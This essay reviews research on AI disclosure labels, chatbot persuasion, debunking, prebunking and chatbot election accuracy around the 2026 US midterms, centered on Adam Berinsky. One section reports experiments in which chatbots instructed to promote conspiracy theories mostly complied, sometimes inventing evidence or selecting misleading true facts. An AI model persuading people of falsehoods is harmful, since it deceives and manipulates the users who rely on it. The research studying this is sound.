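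The messages raised support by an average of 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed that increase by only 0.1 points compared with no label, with a margin of error of about 2 points. Nearly 95% of people who saw the label believed that AI was the author, so they hadn't ignored it.

The difference probably arises because a picture of Trump confronting police officers persuades people by looking like evidence that the event took place, and a label saying that AI made it removes that evidence. An argument for paying student athletes gives reasons, which readers can find convincing whoever wrote them. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that their label made the article seem less accurate without reducing support for the policy it described.

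Gallegos and colleagues chose issues on which few people have firm views, and they called the AI an "expert," which may have made it more credible. Still, their result suggests that labels would offer little protection against the campaign chatbots that Berinsky helped test. Those chatbots also persuaded people largely through factual claims.

### Rules and the 2026 midterms

Governments have gone ahead with labels anyway. China has required them on AI-made text, images, audio and video since September 2025, with penalties for removing them. The EU's AI Act requires labels on deepfakes and some other AI content, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's global revenue. The EU requirement was due to start in August 2026. In March of that year, Helberger, Miotto and Cools (2026) were still summarizing research for the EU's AI Office on how to design the labels, in *Understanding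 AI transparency*.

The United States relies largely on state laws. California passed a law in 2024 that calls for clear disclosures on AI-made images, video and audio. By that October, about two dozen states had rules requiring labels on political ads that use AI, according to Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024). Meta, Google and TikTok also have labeling policies.

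These rules did not produce much disclosure in the 2026 midterms. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found at least 164 ads made or enhanced with AI by early September (*At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle*, 2026). By mid-October the count was 220 (Greenwood, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*, 2026). More than 70% of the AI campaign videos had no disclosure (Rogelberg, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, 2026).

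The 70% of AI ads without disclosures may not all have broken the law. In *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, Franz and Ridout (2026) blame the missing disclosures on a patchwork of state legislation. The true share could also be higher than 70%, because researchers can more easily miss AI ads without disclosures.

Campaigns have a good reason to leave labels off where they can. Scott Brennen told Marketplace that he and his team at New York University tested disclosures on political ads and found that they hurt the candidates who had used AI. If the implied authenticity effect also applies to video ads, which these experiments did not test, a campaign that doesn't label its AI-generated ads may even benefit when another campaign does.

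## Does he think people will trust AI, and can chatbots correct falsehoods?

Berinsky thinks people who distrust AI will discount the information it gives them, but he doesn't think Americans dislike it especially strongly. In experiments, including one in a paper he co-wrote, chatbots correct falsehoods. They can also promote falsehoods about as effectively when instructed to.

### Distrust of AI

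Berinsky discussed public opinion of AI with Shira Ovide of The Washington Post in March 2026, according to Daniel's *AI is just another technology Americans don’t like but can’t stop using* (2026). He said that people who distrust AI won't trust its outputs, whereas they may not need to trust social media to use it, as MIT Political Science reports. One reason may be that social media mostly carries posts by other people, whom readers can judge one by one, while a chatbot writes the answer itself.

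Ovide also paraphrased him as saying that unfavorable opinions of AI "aren't that bad" compared with Americans' low confidence in big business, Congress and newspapers, according to MIT News. In a CNN survey that month, 56% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans had an unfavorable opinion of AI, according to RealClearBooks' *Is Everyone Using AI Better Than Me?* (2026). Polls like this one are a poor guide to whether people will believe a chatbot, because a person can resent what AI does to jobs and still accept its answer about a tax rule.

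### What if people think the chatbot is biased?

In his 2024 lecture, Berinsky said "we really need to think about who delivers the message." He was talking about political leaders, but a chatbot that corrects a rumor is also a messenger. A chatbot belongs to no party, but people may come to think it favors one, especially as Donald Trump and Elon Musk keep calling AI "woke."

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, tested how much that would matter. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each person had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT, which had instructions to argue for the economists' view without deception. Before it began, the researchers randomly assigned people to one of four groups:

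- The control group saw only a waiting screen.
- The second group read that AI systems can be biased even though their makers try to prevent it.
- The third read that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the party they opposed.
- The fourth read a similar warning, plus facts linking OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to that party. Republicans saw a photo of him with Nancy Pelosi, and Democrats saw one of him with Trump.

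On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points in the control group, 0.93 in the third group and 0.86 in the fourth. The fourth group's warning, the strongest, reduced the effect by 28% (plus or minus about 12 percentage points). Of the people who had agreed strongly with the mistaken belief, 34% in the control group gave it up entirely, compared with 22% in the fourth group. The general caution about bias reduced the effect less than either partisan warning did.

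People who saw the strongest warning didn't tune out. They wrote more and argued more. The effect didn't differ significantly between Republicans and Democrats.

Taken literally, Berinsky's remark to the Post is too strong, because people who had just read that ChatGPT was against their party still moved almost three-quarters as far as the control group. But the strongest warning lowered general trust in AI by only 0.10 SD, so we can learn little from the experiment about people who deeply distrust AI, many of whom would never start the conversation. Years of attacks by politicians might do more damage than one screen of text. The experiment also covered only one short chat with one model, on topics where the model could appeal to an expert consensus.

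Warnings can help when a chatbot is trying to manipulate people. In Orchinik and Rand's *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), 3,208 Americans talked to a chatbot that usually argued against their view on a political issue. Some first read a warning that people can prompt chatbots to persuade and that the answers may be one-sided. Their attitudes changed about half as much as those of people who weren't warned, and the warning did not significantly reduce their general trust in AI. Telling people which side the chatbot would argue for made no further difference.

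The "half" is an average of percentages across many topics. On a 100-point scale, people without a warning moved 8.4 points on average, and the warning reduced that shift by about 2 points. Averaging percentages weights the topics differently from averaging points, so the warning may well have removed less than half of the effect where the chatbot was most persuasive. Orchinik and Rand didn't test whether the warning makes people resist accurate corrections. It might, since labels on AI images make people doubt true posts.

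### Berinsky's work on AI corrections

Berinsky sees some promise in AI as a remedy for misinformation. When the audience asked about it in October 2024, he said AI is "not all bad" but that he wanted to be "very cautious in thinking about how we deploy this," MIT News reported. He collaborated with David Rand on a project on using AI against misinformation.

The Russell Sage Foundation's *Adam Berinsky* describes a broader project in which he planned to test existing remedies such as unlikely sources, develop interactive corrections that use AI, and find out whether several remedies work better together. Combining remedies would test the Swiss cheese idea from his book. One possible bundle would pair "accuracy prompts," which remind people to consider whether something is true before they share it, with training in how to spot manipulation.

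The interactive part led to *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* (Rabb, Levontin and colleagues), which Berinsky and Rand published with four others. Rand (2025) announced it as a working paper in November 2025, in *AI dialogues reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories and antisemitism*. In January 2025 the team recruited 1,224 Americans who believed at least one of six antisemitic conspiracy theories, such as the claim that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events. All the participants described their belief and their reasons for it. Some then discussed it with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had been told to debunk it. Others talked to Claude about working from home, and a third group only read that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory.

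On a 100-point scale, the debunking chat lowered people's confidence in their belief by 13.1 points compared with the chat about working from home, and by 9.3 points compared with the bare warning. So most of the drop came from the chatbot's arguments rather than the warning. A chatbot suits this task partly because it can respond to whatever reasons someone gives. Of all the claims participants made in support of the "Great Replacement" theory, 60% came from just one person each, so a leaflet could not answer them all.

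Using the same method as Lin and colleagues' election study, Rabb and colleagues estimated that 49% of the initial effect remained after about 37 days. This time, belief also differed significantly between the groups in the simpler comparison, so the evidence that the effect lasted is stronger.

These results go beyond Berinsky's death panels experiments, in which corrections hardly changed the share of believers. Everyone in this study started as a believer, and many became less confident. But among those who talked to the debunking chatbot and returned for the follow-up, average confidence fell from 82 to 67 and then rose to 70, still well above the midpoint. The average participant was still far from definitely rejecting the belief, which is Berinsky's standard. The chats also worked less well on people who held the most antisemitic conspiracy beliefs.

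Rabb and colleagues say the main obstacle is engagement, because a chatbot can't correct people who won't talk to it. This is much the same as the delivery problem Berinsky described for campaigns. Rabb's team suggests building debunking into search engines and social media, or asking trusted messengers to recommend it. People may also see the chatbot as part of the conspiracy.

### The same chatbots can mislead

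*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a chatbot then argued either for or against it. Berinsky considers uncertain people like these the easiest to persuade.

The first experiment used OpenAI's GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, the second used the standard version, and the third used the standard version with an instruction to use only accurate arguments. The fourth used newer models and allowed them to invent evidence. The table shows the average change in belief reported by Costello and colleagues on a 100-point scale.

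| Chatbot | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

The chatbots were not consistently more persuasive when they argued for the truth. GPT-4o's standard safeguards rarely stopped it from arguing for the conspiracy theory, which it did in 97% of the conversations where it was told to.

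Telling the model to be accurate cut the harmful effect by about two-thirds and barely reduced the useful one. Part of the reduction came from the 15% of conversations in which the model failed to argue for the theory, often because the accurate facts it presented were evidence against it. In the other conversations, the model could still raise belief by choosing suggestive true facts and leaving out the context. Fact-checkers who look at one claim at a time would have trouble catching this.

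The fourth experiment also included GPT-5.2, which mostly refused to promote the theories or argued against them. Belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince. So a company can build a capable chatbot that resists this kind of misuse, although the other three models mostly complied. When Gemini 3 Pro argued for a conspiracy theory, 89% of its factual claims were false.

The damage was reversible, at least at first. After the standard GPT-4o promoted a theory, a second conversation correcting its false claims lowered belief to slightly below where it had started. But this was in the same session, and the researchers told people that the AI had misled them. Outside an experiment, someone would have to notice the deception and reach the person before the false belief became entrenched.

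People were also more careful about what they would post. In the fourth experiment, the proportion willing to share a mock post supporting a theory fell by 24 percentage points after the chatbots argued against the theory. It rose by no more than 9 points with any model when the chatbots argued for one. Nobody published the posts.

In all four experiments, people who trusted AI more shifted their views further in whichever direction the chatbot argued. This fits Berinsky's remark about trust, although it is only a correlation. It also means greater trust in AI would make people easier both to correct and to mislead. Frequent users of AI were harder to persuade, while party and ideology made no clear difference.

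### Warnings written before the rumor arrives

Another approach, called prebunking, is to warn people about a rumor before they encounter it. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, tested this on 5,432 registered voters in the last two weeks before the 2024 presidential election. GPT-4o wrote material that refuted rumors about noncitizens voting or about dead people on the voter rolls. People either read it as an article or went through it with a chatbot, while a control group got AI-written material on other subjects. Everyone then read two real published articles that promoted the rumors.

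On a scale from 0 to 10, the warnings lowered belief in the rumors by 0.32 points right away and by 0.20 points after the election, one to three weeks later. They also lowered belief in rumors the material hadn't covered, by 0.48 points at first and 0.44 later. Confidence in the national election rose slightly, but that gain was no longer clear after the vote, when Republicans' confidence jumped because their candidate had won.

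Savat (2026), in *Using AI to fight election misinformation works, WashU research finds*, describes a companion study of 4,293 voters and five rumors. Belief rose by 0.43 points on a 10-point scale among people who read a false article without a warning, and fell slightly among those who had read a warning first. The effect was smaller a week later. Human experts had refined the AI's instructions, but further human review of each article made no measurable difference.

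These effects are much smaller than those of debunking chats. But the articles reduced belief in rumors about as well as the chatbots did. Only about one person in nine got an article, so the study could have missed a small difference. Short articles are much easier to deliver than conversations, because an election office could post one as soon as a rumor appeared and readers wouldn't have to agree to talk with a chatbot. The warnings also reduced belief even though they had to describe the rumors to refute them, which is somewhat reassuring given Berinsky's earlier worry about repetition.

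### Do people get worse at judging news themselves?

AI assistance may have a drawback that doesn't show up in a single session. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) followed 67 people through three sessions over four weeks. In each session, people judged whether news items were real or fake, discussed them with an AI chatbot, and then judged new items alone.

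Participants were 21% more accurate with the chatbot's help. But by the fourth week, their accuracy on new items without help was about 15 percentage points lower than before the study, and roughly a quarter of them felt that they were improving, MIT News reported. People may have stopped practicing the skill because the chatbot did the work. The study was small, though, and everyone in it used the AI, so fatigue or boredom could account for some of the decline. The result is a reason to run a larger experiment that includes a group without the chatbot's help.

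### Tracking what chatbots tell voters

Voters mostly use ordinary chatbots that haven't been instructed to persuade. About half of American adults used chatbots in June 2026, and about four in ten used them to search for information, according to a Pew survey cited in States United's *AI and Elections*.

For the 2026 midterms, Berinsky launched the LLM Election Observatory, a public dashboard of what popular chatbots say about the election, with Chara Podimata of MIT's business school and Charles Stewart III, an MIT political scientist who studies elections. Every few days, the team asks the chatbots the same questions about subjects such as the certification of results, divisive issues and who will win. The team also varies what it tells the chatbots about the user, including location, party and identity, as Abazorius (2026) explains in *Q&A*. Keeping the wording of the questions the same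 lets the researchers look for changes over time and differences between users.

Some differences would be harmless. A chatbot should give voters in Ohio and Texas different registration deadlines. It would be more worrying if Democrats and Republicans got different accounts of whether an election was fair.

The project builds on a study of the 2024 election that Podimata, but not Berinsky, co-wrote. For *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen and colleagues (2025) put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models and collected over 16 million responses. According to MIT CSAIL's *Peering inside political AI*, adding details about the user's identity changed which traits the models attributed to candidates, which issues they emphasized and how they predicted exit polls. Some models changed a lot and others hardly at all. Podimata told Fortune (2025)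 that researchers should repeat such studies at every election.

The Observatory had few results by September 2026. The researchers told The New York Times that it was too early for firm conclusions about bias or accuracy, and that they were still working out how to analyze the data rigorously. Berinsky said voters should be wary of treating AI as a neutral source, according to MIT Political Science's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*. Because the dashboard simulates voters, it can show what a chatbot might tell someone but not whether that person would believe it.

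*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) is a separate, early test of chatbots' accuracy. For it, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a nonprofit that studies extremism and disinformation, collected 2,400 election questions and answers from six chatbots. When a question assumed something false, such as widespread voting by noncitizens, the chatbots refuted the claim 91% of the time in English and endorsed it only about 1% of the time, according to *Voters Are Asking AI About Elections. The Results Are Mixed* (Greenwood, 2026).

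The chatbots did worse on ordinary questions from voters. 29% of the answers in English were incomplete, outdated or wrong, and 55% of those in Spanish had problems. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for Election Day.
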